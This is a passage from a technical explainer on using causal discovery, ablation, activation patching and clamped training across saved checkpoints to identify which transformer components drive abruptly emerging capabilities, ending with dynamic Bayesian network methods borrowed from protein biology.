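# Causal discovery across training checkpoints and the components behind emergent capabilities

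## Background: checkpoints, components, interventions and causal graphs

Causal discovery is a family of statistical methods for inferring from data which variables influence which others. Some of these methods use recordings over time of a system that experimenters have disturbed, such as a cell in which they have switched off a gene. A neural network in training resembles such a system and is much easier to disturb. Researchers can save copies of it as it learns, switch off any part of any copy, and measure how its performance changes. Language models sometimes gain an ability within a short stretch of training after showing no trace of it for a long time. The question is whether causal discovery, applied to the results of such disturbances, can show which parts of the network caused the ability to appear.

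Repeating a pattern is a simple ability of this kind. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave language models a string of tokens (the words, word pieces or digits that a model handles as single units) that begins with 1 and ends with 8 and 9, followed by the same string without its final 9. The right continuation is 9. In a training run that they plot in detail, the probability the model gives to 9 stays very small over successive saved copies, then jumps between two consecutive copies. They tested five model sizes, with ten models of each size that differed in their random starting point, or seed. Some of the smaller models never acquired the ability, but all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, at different times in training.

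While the ability improved sharply, two parts of the network changed from spreading their attention almost evenly over the text to focusing on particular tokens. This timing does not show whether the two parts produced the ability. A third change may have caused both the attention shifts and the improvement, or dozens of other parts may have each contributed a little.

### The components of a transformer

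Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which starts as a representation of the token at that position and changes from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and all of them read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

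h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and Attention(h) is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. This makes it practical to remove one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. However, a head in layer 5 takes as input a stream that already contains the output of layers 1 to 4, so changing an early component also changes what later ones compute.

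An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the larger the weight its position receives, and the weights add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

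"Component" is the general word for any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit. It can be an attention head, an MLP block or a learned feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some concept. (Activations are the numbers that the network computes for a given input, as opposed to its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next until training changes them.)

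Two heads in different layers are enough to repeat a pattern. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the steps on the sequence "a b c a b", where the right continuation is c:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends, at every position, to the position just before it, and writes that earlier token's identity into the stream. The position that holds c now also carries the information "preceded by b".
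2. In a later layer, an induction head computes its keys from what the first head has written. When the model reaches the second b, the head's query fits the key of a position preceded by b, and that is where c stands.
3. The induction head therefore attends to c and copies it to the output.

Neither head can do this alone, which already hints at the difficulty of saying which component "causes" the ability.

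### Checkpoints and their spacing

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one step of training, where a step is one update of the weights on one batch of text. Most developers publish only the final weights. Researchers who study training most often use Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), 11 come from the start of training, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and the other 143 come at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. All the models were trained on the same data in the same order, according to *Pythia* (2023), and researchers can link any checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then.

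Pythia's public checkpoints are far apart in terms of data. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the size of a Pythia step as 2,097,152 tokens, so neighbouring late checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart in a run of about 300 billion. There is no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, when the model trains on roughly a billion tokens and changes a lot.

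Most other suites have more widely spaced checkpoints early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed many checkpoints around step 1,000 for *Learning to Read Out*. They found that Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000 in its first training stage, that TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000 (10 billion tokens), and that SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart (about 94 billion tokens). Anyone who wants a finer record has to train a model and save or test it more often. Baherwani and colleagues did this in a separate set of 5,000-step runs, testing for new abilities every ten steps. This is practical for a model of 160 million parameters but much less so for a large one.

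### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative to see what the model loses. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on an unrelated input, and the choice can change the result. A head may never output zero in normal operation, so zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, and part of the damage may come from that mismatch. An average output, or one from an unrelated input, stays closer to what later layers usually receive.

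Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains it with an example in which the model answers Paris to a clean input about the Eiffel Tower and Rome to a corrupted input that names the Colosseum instead. The researcher records a component's activation on the clean input, then runs the corrupted input and overwrites the component's activation with the recorded one. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, that component carries information that determines the answer. The activation can also come from an earlier or later checkpoint of the same model, with the input kept the same.

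Both techniques measure an effect as a difference in a score with and without the intervention. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified:

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x; S ← r))

The model is f, the input is x, and S is the component or set of components under study. The expression S ← r means replacing the activation of S with the value r and running everything downstream as usual. M is the score, often the probability of the right token or the difference between its logit and that of a wrong answer. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.90, and setting a certain head's output to zero lowers that probability to 0.25, the head's effect is 0.65.

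When researchers patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, they often report the share of performance recovered, which is the gain from the patch divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. If Paris has a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run, 0.82 in the clean run and 0.50 after the patch, the component recovers 0.48 out of 0.80, or 60 per cent. The measure becomes erratic when the gap is small, as it is at early checkpoints, where the model can hardly do the task on any input.

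Repeating such a measurement at every checkpoint shows how each component's effect changes during training. A causal discovery method would use these effects and the model's task score at each checkpoint as input.

### What "emergent" means

"Emergent" has several definitions in the literature. The best known, from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues quoted in *Emergence* (2025), calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Across the checkpoints of a single training run, an emergent capability is one that is absent for much of training and then appears within a short interval. Baherwani and colleagues define the point of emergence as the first step at which the correct token becomes the model's most likely prediction. Because they can test the model only at checkpoints, they estimate this step as the midpoint between the last failure and the first success.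 If a model fails at step 5,000 and succeeds at step 6,000, they record step 5,500, which may be off by up to 500 steps in either direction.

Researchers dispute whether the abruptness is real or comes from the scoring rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), argued that pass/fail scores can make smooth progress look sudden. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.35 when p is 0.9 and 0.82 when p is 0.98, so a steady climb in p looks like a long flat stretch and then a steep rise. Scoring the probability of the right answer avoids this, and some reported jumps then disappear, but others remain. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025),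 found that performance on certain tasks rises sharply once a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous scores. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all. It doesn't explain the jump on the repetition task, where the answer is a single token and the probability itself jumps. However, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can give the same two readings for a smooth climb over 800 steps as for a jump within ten steps.

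A score can also mislead about timing because all of these measurements use the unembedding matrix, which the model has to learn too. He et al. took the final vector that the one-billion-parameter Pythia model computes at step 1,000 for the words "The keys to the cabinet". The vector favours the incorrect "is" when decoded with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000, but the correct "are" when decoded with the matrix from the end of training. They locate the main reorganisation of the matrix between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through Pythia's training. An ability that seems to appear in that window may have been present inside the network earlier, before the unembedding matrix could decode it.

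Interest in abrupt changes during training goes back largely to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss). In every model with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. On Pythia's schedule,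 that window would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contain only one public checkpoint.

Olsson and colleagues were cautious about inferring causation from the coincidence. They had only 15 points in time for their large models. They also raised the possibility of a hidden common cause, such as the network learning during this window to pass results from one layer to another through the residual stream. That would make possible both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. Causal graphs express such questions formally, as questions about the direction of arrows between variables.

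### Causal graphs, the do-operator and equivalent graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that it directly influences. Take three quantities, measured at the same step in many training runs that differ only in their seed:

- T, how strongly an early head attends to the previous token
- I, how strongly a later head shows the induction pattern
- R, the probability of the right token on the repetition task

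Suppose that T, I and R tend to be high in the same runs and low in the same runs, and that among runs with the same value of I, knowing T does not help predict R. Three graphs with no superfluous arrows produce this pattern: the chain T → I → R, the reversed chain T ← I ← R, and the fork T ← I → R. Data generated by any one of them fits all three equally well, so observing more runs would not distinguish them. Observation does rule out a fourth graph, T → I ← R, because T and R would then be unrelated across all runs and related only among runs with the same I.

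An arrow from R to I is possible because the graph describes training, where the model's errors on repeated text determine how the next update changes the heads. Performance can therefore influence components as well as the other way round, even though each forward pass computes the heads before the output.

Intervention breaks the tie. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(I = i) for an experiment that sets I to the value i from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. The do-operator separates seeing from doing. The expression p(R | I = i) describes R in the runs where I happened to equal i, while p(R | do(I = i)) describes R in runs where an experimenter forced it to. On the graph, the operation erases every arrow that points into I and leaves the others alone. For the chain T → I → R, the joint probability before the intervention is

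p(t, i, r) = p(t) · p(i | t) · p(r | i)

and under do(I = i) the middle factor drops out:

p(t, r | do(I = i)) = p(t) · p(r | i)

So T keeps its old distribution and R responds. The same reasoning gives a different prediction for each graph.

| Graph | Setting T changes | Setting I changes |
|---|---|---|
| T → I → R | I and R | R only |
| T ← I ← R | nothing else | T only |
| T ← I → R | nothing else | T and R |

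If an experimenter sets T and sees no response, they can rule out the chain T → I → R, but two graphs remain. Setting I distinguishes all three graphs. The value of an intervention therefore depends on its target as well as its precision.

Causal discovery automates this kind of elimination. Given data from observations, interventions or both, an algorithm looks for the graphs that fit and returns either one graph or a set of equivalent ones. The number of possible graphs without loops grows quickly, from 25 on three variables to about four billion billion on ten, and even a small language model has more than a hundred attention heads.

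This notation can also describe the common cause that Olsson and colleagues worried about. Let H be the network's unmeasured ability to pass results between layers, and suppose that H influences both I and R while no arrow joins I and R. Runs with a strong induction head will then have a high score on the task, so p(R | I = i) rises with i. But forcing I up or down would not change R.

Ablation and patching are interventions in the sense of the do-operator, since they set a component's activation regardless of its inputs. Methods that turn the results into a graph usually rely on three assumptions. Acyclicity means that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, which is doubtful for components that learn from each other's output. Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones, and H in the example above would violate it. The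 assumption of stable intervention effects is that influences stay the same over time and that an intervention alters only its target, which is hard to reconcile with components whose role changes during training.

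## Ablating a saved checkpoint and intervening during training

A component can drive a capability in three senses. It can be the component the model now uses to perform the task, the last one still missing just before the capability appears, or the one that makes the others learn.

Ablating a component in a saved checkpoint shows whether the model uses it at that point in training. Copying a later activation or later weights into an earlier checkpoint shows whether the earlier model lacked that component. To find out whether a component makes others learn, a researcher needs a training-time intervention, which changes the component and lets training continue. These three experiments can give different answers even in a model with only two weights.

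### A model with two weights

Suppose a model's output is the product of two numbers, a and b, and the target is 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Training starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, so the first output is 0.005. The weights can stand for two components in a row: a multiplies an input of 1 and passes the result on, and b multiplies what it receives. Each step of gradient descent moves both weights a little way down the slope of the loss. With η as the learning rate, the changes are

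Δa = η · b(1 − ab)

Δb = η · a(1 − ab)

The size of each weight sets how fast the other changes. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this dynamical feedback and use models of this kind to explain abrupt learning in larger networks. Let time t be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, so one unit of time is 100 steps when η = 0.01. When η is small, the weights closely follow da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

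Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal. So a² and b² grow at the same rate, and a² − b² stays at its starting value, 0.25 − 0.0001 = 0.2499. Training ends when ab = 1. Substituting b = 1/a into a² − b² = 0.2499 gives a² = 1.133, so the final weights are a = 1.064 and b = 0.940. As *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) points out, this conserved difference fixes the endpoint for any pair of positive starting weights.

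The speed follows from the same rule. Writing p for the output ab, the two equations combine into

dp/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − p) = (1 − p) · √(0.2499² + 4p²)

Integrating from p = 0.005 to p = 0.9 gives a time of 2.39 units, or about 240 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

From this starting point the output climbs fairly steadily. A more abrupt rise needs two small weights. If both start at 0.01, Nam and colleagues' solution becomes p = 1/(1 + 9999e^(−2t)). The output then stays below 0.1 for 3.5 units of time and climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in the next 2.2. But equal weights would make the components indistinguishable, so the unequal start is more useful here.

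The table follows the unequal run and shows what ablations and transplants would do at each checkpoint.

| Time | a | b | Output ab | Lost by ablating a | Lost by ablating b | Output with final b | Output with final a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.470 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.658 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 0.829 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.882 |
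| 3 | 1.049 | 0.923 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| End | 1.064 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### Ablating a frozen checkpoint

Setting either a or b to zero makes the output zero, so the model loses exactly ab in both cases. The two ablation series are therefore identical at every checkpoint, and no statistical method could use them to tell which weight is which. They correctly show that the model needs both weights equally at every moment, but not how training produced them.

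The ablations also don't show that a is nearly halfway to its final value at the start, while b has hardly begun to develop. Ablating a has an effect of only 0.005 at that point, because a component contributes little until its partner has developed too. The same is true of the previous-token head and the induction head, since neither can repeat a pattern alone.

In a real model, the choice of score can make early ablations even less informative. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small on simple addition, where its accuracy was 0.0 per cent. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it can't show damage from an ablation, but the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −7.44 nats, can still fall. At checkpoints before a capability appears, a pass/fail score has this problem for every component. A continuous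 score solves it but wouldn't separate a from b, whose effects on a continuous score are already identical.

Huang also found a common programming mistake that makes an ablation remove something other than the intended head. In GPT-2, a final matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer before the result enters the residual stream. Zeroing a head-sized slice after this mixing removes part of every head's output. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct ablation, and the two methods had no head in common among their top five. Repeating the mistake at every checkpoint would produce a smooth, reproducible series that doesn't measure the effect of removing the intended head.

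### Copying later weights or activations into an earlier checkpoint

Transplanting the final b into the first checkpoint raises the output from 0.005 to 0.5 × 0.940 = 0.470. Transplanting the final a raises it only to 1.064 × 0.01 = 0.011. These results show that the first checkpoint lacks b, which ablation could not show.

The contrast fades quickly, though. At time 1 the final b adds 0.315 to the output and the final a adds 0.179, but by time 3 they add only 0.018 and 0.014. To find out what was missing, a researcher needs a checkpoint from before the capability appeared, and widely spaced checkpoints may not include a good one.

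The result also depends on whether the researcher copies weights or activations. If the researcher copies b's output from the final checkpoint into the first, the model's output becomes 1 regardless of a, because b is the last component and its output is the model's answer. If the researcher copies b's weight instead, b computes its output from the weak signal that the early a supplies, and the model's output gets less than halfway to 1.

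*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did both in language models. The task was to complete sentences that mention two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model prefers the repeated name, choosing correctly between the two in only 32 per cent of cases. In the fully trained model, one attention head lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 2,000, this head gives less than one per cent of its attention to the second mention of that name.

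They copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The average logit difference between the right and the wrong name rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and the model chose the right name in 69 per cent of cases. This closed 35 per cent of the gap to the fully trained model. Copying the weights in the same way closed 68 per cent of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41 per cent in the one-billion-parameter model. When they inserted the head's final activation instead of its weights into the 160-million-parameter model, the logit difference rose by 0.58.

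A transplant could help merely because later weights are better in general. To check this, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight other heads together. This widened the gap slightly in the 160-million-parameter model and closed 11 and 6 per cent of it in the two larger ones. So the suppressing head was a large part of what the early model lacked, though not all of it.

Baherwani and colleagues applied the same idea to the last checkpoint before a capability appears. They ran the next checkpoint on the same prompt, recorded each head's attention pattern, and substituted those patterns into the earlier model, leaving its value vectors and weights alone. Doing this for up to 16 heads at once recovered most of the jump in the probability of the correct token. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use these patterns, and they conclude that learning to attend to the right tokens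 is the bottleneck.

Their list of heads needs some care because they picked the heads that raised the probability most on the same prompt, so some success was built in. They also left out heads whose attention to the first token of the text was growing everywhere, a common behavior known as an attention sink, including many of the heads with the largest effects. The remaining heads have patterns a person can interpret, but they may not account for everything the earlier checkpoint lacked.

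Dahiya and Blondin say that their result shows what was missing but not why it came late. The suppressing head may not have been useful until other heads had learned to copy names, or the order in which the heads developed may come from the training data. They write that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or interfering with the copying heads during training, then seeing what happens to suppression.

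### Intervening while the model learns

In the two-weight model, the equations show directly that b, the missing component, grows because of a. At the start, b grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.995 = 0.4975 per unit of time, and a grows at 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.00995. The rate for b is fifty times higher because a is already large and b is not.

Nobody has such equations for a language model, so researchers would have to experiment. Holding a at 0 throughout training makes db/dt = 0, so b stays at 0.01. Holding b at 0 likewise keeps a at 0.5, so neither weight can learn while the other is held at 0.

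Holding a weight at a value other than zero shows how much it speeds up or delays the capability. If one weight stays at c and the other starts at z, the output follows dp/dt = c²(1 − p), and the time to reach 0.9 is

t = (1/c²) · ln((1 − cz)/0.1)

With a at 1, this gives ln(0.99/0.1) = 2.29. With b at 1, it gives ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. The untouched run takes 2.39.

| Value at which the weight stays | Time to 0.9, holding a | Time to 0.9, holding b |
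|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| its starting value | 9.2 | about 23,000 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| its final value | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The result depends heavily on the value at which the experimenter holds the weights. Holding them at 1 makes b look far more important than a, because holding b saves 0.8 units and holding a saves only 0.1. Holding them at their own final values makes the two look nearly equal. Freezing each at its starting value gives the most lopsided result, because a can do most of its job at 0.5 but b can do almost none at 0.01. A claim that a component speeds up a capability is incomplete unless it includes the value at which that component was held.

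These times also mix two effects. Holding b at 1 gives the model a component it lacked, as a transplant would, and also changes how fast a learns. Comparing the two experiments at the same point in training separates the effects. Setting b to 1 in the ordinary checkpoint from time 1 gives an output of 0.70, the value a has reached by then. Holding b at 1 from the start of training gives 0.82 at time 1. The extra 0.12 is what a learned because b was present. Fixing a at 1 instead gives 0.49 and 0.64, so b gained 0.15 because a was present.

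In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on a product of three vectors, a simple model of an abrupt change, before clamping parts of real induction heads. They first trained the model normally, then replaced two of the vectors with their correct values at each checkpoint and measured the loss. The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, because the third vector had learned alongside the other two and was delayed with them. When they instead clamped the two vectors at their correct values from the start of training, the loss followed a smooth exponential curve. The delay came from the interaction between the vectors during training, so replacing vectors at saved checkpoints could not remove it.

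In larger networks, a component can be very important for learning but hardly matter afterwards. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Some of its units respond mainly to one class of image. In the early and middle layers of the trained network, ablating the most selective units first does less damage than ablating units in random order, which suggests that the selective units are unimportant.

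Ranadive and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in those layers. Accuracy was clearly lower throughout training when the penalty applied from the beginning, but a network penalized only from the fifth pass through the data onwards did almost as well as one trained without the penalty. Starting the penalty after only one pass was also harmless, so the units seem to help the network learn during the very first pass.

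Ablations at early checkpoints hinted at this, since removing the selective units did more harm then than later. But they could only show that the network used the units at the time. Only the penalty showed that final accuracy depended on having had them. However, a penalty changes the loss that every weight learns from, and the strong early penalty also made the network favour some classes in its predictions, so the harm may not come entirely from the missing selectivity.

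Baherwani and colleagues intervened more directly, using a synthetic task where the right attention pattern is known. A small transformer had to predict successive states of a row of cells, each of which depends on its close neighbours in the previous state. With 512 cells per state, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a constant bias towards the right cells to every head's attention scores throughout training, learning began after about 100 steps, however long the row was. This is better evidence for their claim about the bottleneck than patching could provide, because the rest of the network did learn sooner. This method requires knowing the right pattern beforehand, which is rarely possible in natural language.

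### Why a series of ablations is observational about learning

An ablation at a saved checkpoint changes a copy of the model. The training run continued from the intact weights, so ablating the checkpoint from step 2,000 does not affect the one from step 3,000.

The do-operator makes the difference exact. Let aₜ and bₜ be the weights at checkpoint t and yₜ the output. Ablating a at that checkpoint measures

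p(yₜ | do(aₜ = 0))

Whether a makes b learn is a question about

p(bₜ₊₁ | do(aₜ = 0))

Ablating saved checkpoints cannot measure the second quantity, however many checkpoints there are. Even ablating at all 154 of Pythia's checkpoints leaves the training run itself unchanged. The resulting data are interventional about how components affect the output within a checkpoint, but only observational about how one checkpoint affects the next. This is why Singh and colleagues call such series correlational, even though each ablation is a causal experiment. The same holds for a series of transplants unless training resumes afterwards.

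Observational records can still carry information about causes. Later checkpoints can't influence earlier ones, which rules out half of the possible arrows between them. But recording the weights themselves in a single run of the two-weight model would not show whether a's growth depends on b. Since a² − b² always equals 0.2499 in that run, b equals √(a² − 0.2499), and a formula that predicts a's growth from a alone fits exactly as well as one that uses b. Runs with other starting weights have different constants, so they would distinguish the two formulas. They would not help with the ablation series, because the two series are identical in every run.

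The causal discovery methods best suited to this problem come from biology. They use recordings of a system that keeps developing while an intervention is in force, as in *Inferring network structure from interventional time-course experiments* (Spencer, Hill and Mukherjee, 2015). A training run with a clamp produces data of this form, but ablating saved checkpoints does not, because the model trained without the ablations. Entering the ablation results as if each ablation had been in force during training would therefore give the algorithm a false description of the experiment.

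An ablation series can still show when the model begins to rely on a component, to within the spacing of the checkpoints. If the model starts using a component only after the capability has appeared, that use is unlikely to have caused the capability. The series can also shorten the list of candidates for intervention during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in three models of about one billion parameters, a screen of the attention heads finds 67 per cent of the relevant circuit between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the way through training. Choosing a few heads from early checkpoints keeps the number of training runs manageable.

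Such a shortlist can omit components that matter. One based on the final checkpoint would have missed Ranadive and colleagues' selective units. In Singh and colleagues' small transformer, ablating any one second-layer head after training reduced accuracy by at most about one per cent, but models trained with only one of these heads learned the task later than the full model. It is safer to draw candidates from several checkpoints and to ablate groups of heads as well as single ones.

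Ablations become more informative when they measure the effect of an intervention made during training. Suppose a researcher clamps one head from the start of training and ablates the others at each checkpoint. If these ablations have different effects than they do in an ordinary run, the difference shows how the clamp changed what the model came to rely on.

The main argument for starting with saved checkpoints is that they take less compute to study. Each measurement needs only forward passes, and none needs the training data, which developers often keep private. Singh and colleagues estimate that clamped training takes about three times as much compute per iteration because it also needs backward passes. They add that clamped models may learn in so many fewer steps that the whole experiment takes less compute, as it did for their two-layer transformer. Even an ordinary training run of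 that model took about seven minutes on a laptop.

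## Learning a causal graph from time courses with interventions

Suppose a researcher trains the same model four times: once normally, once with head A clamped, once with head B clamped, and once with both clamped. At every checkpoint, they measure every component and the task score. Comparing the runs shows which components develop differently when A is clamped, but not whether A influences them directly or through a third component. It also doesn't show which of the unclamped components influence which others. Clamping each component in turn would help, but would require a separate training run for each.

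Cell biologists also have few interventions. Spencer and colleagues had repeated measurements of 48 proteins in cancer cells, but drugs against only two of them. Their causal dynamic Bayesian network estimates the whole graph from both how well each protein's level predicts the others one time step later and what changes when a drug is present.

### One regression for each variable

In a dynamic Bayesian network, each variable depends on its parents at the previous time step. For a run without interventions, the equation for variable j is

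xⱼ(t) = α₁ + Σ βᵢ · xᵢ(t − 1) + ε

Here xⱼ(t) is the logarithm of protein j's level at time t, and the sum runs over the parents of j. The coefficient βᵢ is the strength of parent i's influence, α₁ is a constant, and ε is normally distributed noise. The first measurement has no predecessor, so its equation contains only a separate constant, α₂, and noise. The parents and coefficients stay the same throughout the time course, which is a strong assumption for a model in training.

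Every arrow points forward in time, so A and B can each influence the other at the next step without creating a cycle. A variable can also be its own parent. Spencer and colleagues write that such a self-edge can represent a level that persists or feedback through something unmeasured.

The time order also distinguishes between a chain, a reversed chain and a fork. If the model is correct, only one graph of this type fits unlimited data. Since forward arrows cannot form a loop, the parents of each variable can be estimated separately. Finding a graph on 48 proteins therefore becomes 48 regressions, each used to determine which variables at the previous step belong in one protein's equation.

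### Comparing sets of parents

Adding a parent never makes a regression fit worse, so fit alone would favour as many parents as possible. Spencer and colleagues instead compute the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all values that the coefficients could take. With a standard choice of prior for the coefficients, the average has an exact formula and needs no simulation. Dividing that formula by its value for a variable without parents gives

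p(x | γ) / p(x | ∅) = (n + 1)^(−b/2) · (1 − s · n/(n + 1))^(−(n − 2)/2)

Here γ is a set of b parents, ∅ is the empty set, n is the number of observations, and s is the share of the variation in x that the parents explain once the two constants have been fitted.

The first factor penalises each added parent, and the second increases with fit. With eight time points in each of four conditions, n is 32 and each parent divides the result by √33, or 5.7. A single parent that explains half the variation is still about 3,600 times as well supported as no parent. One that explains 10 per cent is only 0.8 times as well supported, so the data count slightly against it. The two options are equally supported when the parent explains about 11 per cent.

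That threshold is too low when there are many candidates. With 32 observations, the best of 144 completely unrelated variables would typically explain about a quarter of the variation by luck. The method corrects for this with a prior on parent sets:

P(γ) ∝ 1 / C(p, b)

The prior probability of each set of b parents is proportional to 1/C(p, b), where C(p, b) is the number of ways to choose b parents from p candidates. Each set size therefore has the same total prior probability. With 144 candidates, each one-parent set has 1/144 of the prior probability of the empty set. Under this prior, a single parent has to explain about 37 per cent of the variation to make its set as probable as the empty set.

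Multiplying the marginal likelihood by the prior, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the probability of each parent set. The probability of an arrow is the sum over all the sets that contain it:

P(i → j | data) = Σ P(γ | data), over every γ that contains i

In the earlier example of pattern repetition, T is the early head's attention to the previous token, I is the later head's induction pattern, and R is the probability of the right token. Suppose there are again 32 observations, and that T at the previous checkpoint explains 40 per cent of the variation in R, I explains 60 per cent, and the two together explain 62 per cent. For simplicity, the table leaves out R's own past.

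| Parents of R | Share explained | Support relative to no parents | Prior | Probability given the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | below 0.001 |
| T | 0.40 | 274 | 1/6 | 0.002 |
| I | 0.60 | 83,000 | 1/6 | 0.584 |
| T and I | 0.62 | 30,000 | 1/3 | 0.414 |

The arrow from I to R has a probability of 0.584 + 0.414 = 0.998. The arrow from T to R has a probability of only 0.416, although T alone is a good predictor, because T adds little once I is in the equation. With 48 candidates and the same data, the pair would be 66 times less probable than I alone, because it would be one of 1,128 possible pairs.

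Each number is the probability that an arrow belongs in the regression. It does not measure how much R would change if someone set I to a new value, and Spencer and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the two are related.

### How an intervention changes the equations

The method described so far treats all runs alike. The causal extension changes the equations for runs in which an experimenter intervened. The table lists the options for an intervention on X, where W is a parent of X and Y is a child of X. It omits noise and time steps.

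| Type of intervention on X | "Out" form: equation for Y | "In" form: equation for X |
|---|---|---|
| None | α + βX | α + βW |
| Perfect | α | α |
| Mechanism change | α + β\*X | α + β\*W |
| Fixed effect | α + βX + δ | α + βW + δ |
| Perfect with fixed effect | α + δ | α + δ |

A perfect intervention removes the influence, a mechanism change gives it a new coefficient β\*, and a fixed effect adds a constant δ. The "out" forms change how X affects its children, and the "in" forms change how its parents affect X.

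The right choice depends on how the experiment works. Knocking out a gene sets its activity to zero whatever its regulators do, but the missing activity can still affect other genes. This is a perfect "in" intervention, written in do-notation as do(X(0) = 0, ..., X(T − 1) = 0), with one setting for each of the T time points. The drugs in the cancer study target kinases, proteins that act on others by attaching phosphate groups to them. The drug blocks this action but may not stop other proteins from attaching phosphate to the kinase itself. The kinase's measured level can therefore stay high even though it no longer acts on other proteins, which calls for an "out" intervention.

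The fixed effect makes a visible response count as evidence for an arrow. In the "out" form, δ appears only in the equations of X's children. If Y drops whenever the drug is present, making X a parent of Y adds a term to the regression that accounts for the drop.

Spencer and colleagues demonstrate this on three proteins whose relations biologists already know. EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface, influences both AKT and MAPK, and both fall clearly when a drug inhibits EGFR. A network fitted without any record of which runs received the drug follows the curves reasonably well, including those from the drugged cells, but it has no arrow from EGFR to either AKT or MAPK. Several of the intervention models also fit the curves, but of these only the fixed effect and the perfect intervention with a fixed effect give the accepted graph. Reproducing learning curves accurately would likewise be weak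 evidence for a graph of components.

### Tests on simulated and real proteins

Spencer and colleagues ran a test on simulated data, for which the correct answer was known. They simulated 15 variables at 8 time points under four conditions, with no inhibitor, with each of two variables inhibited alone, and with both inhibited. They generated 20 data sets under each of four intervention models, then analysed every data set with all four models, a network without interventions, and simple correlations.

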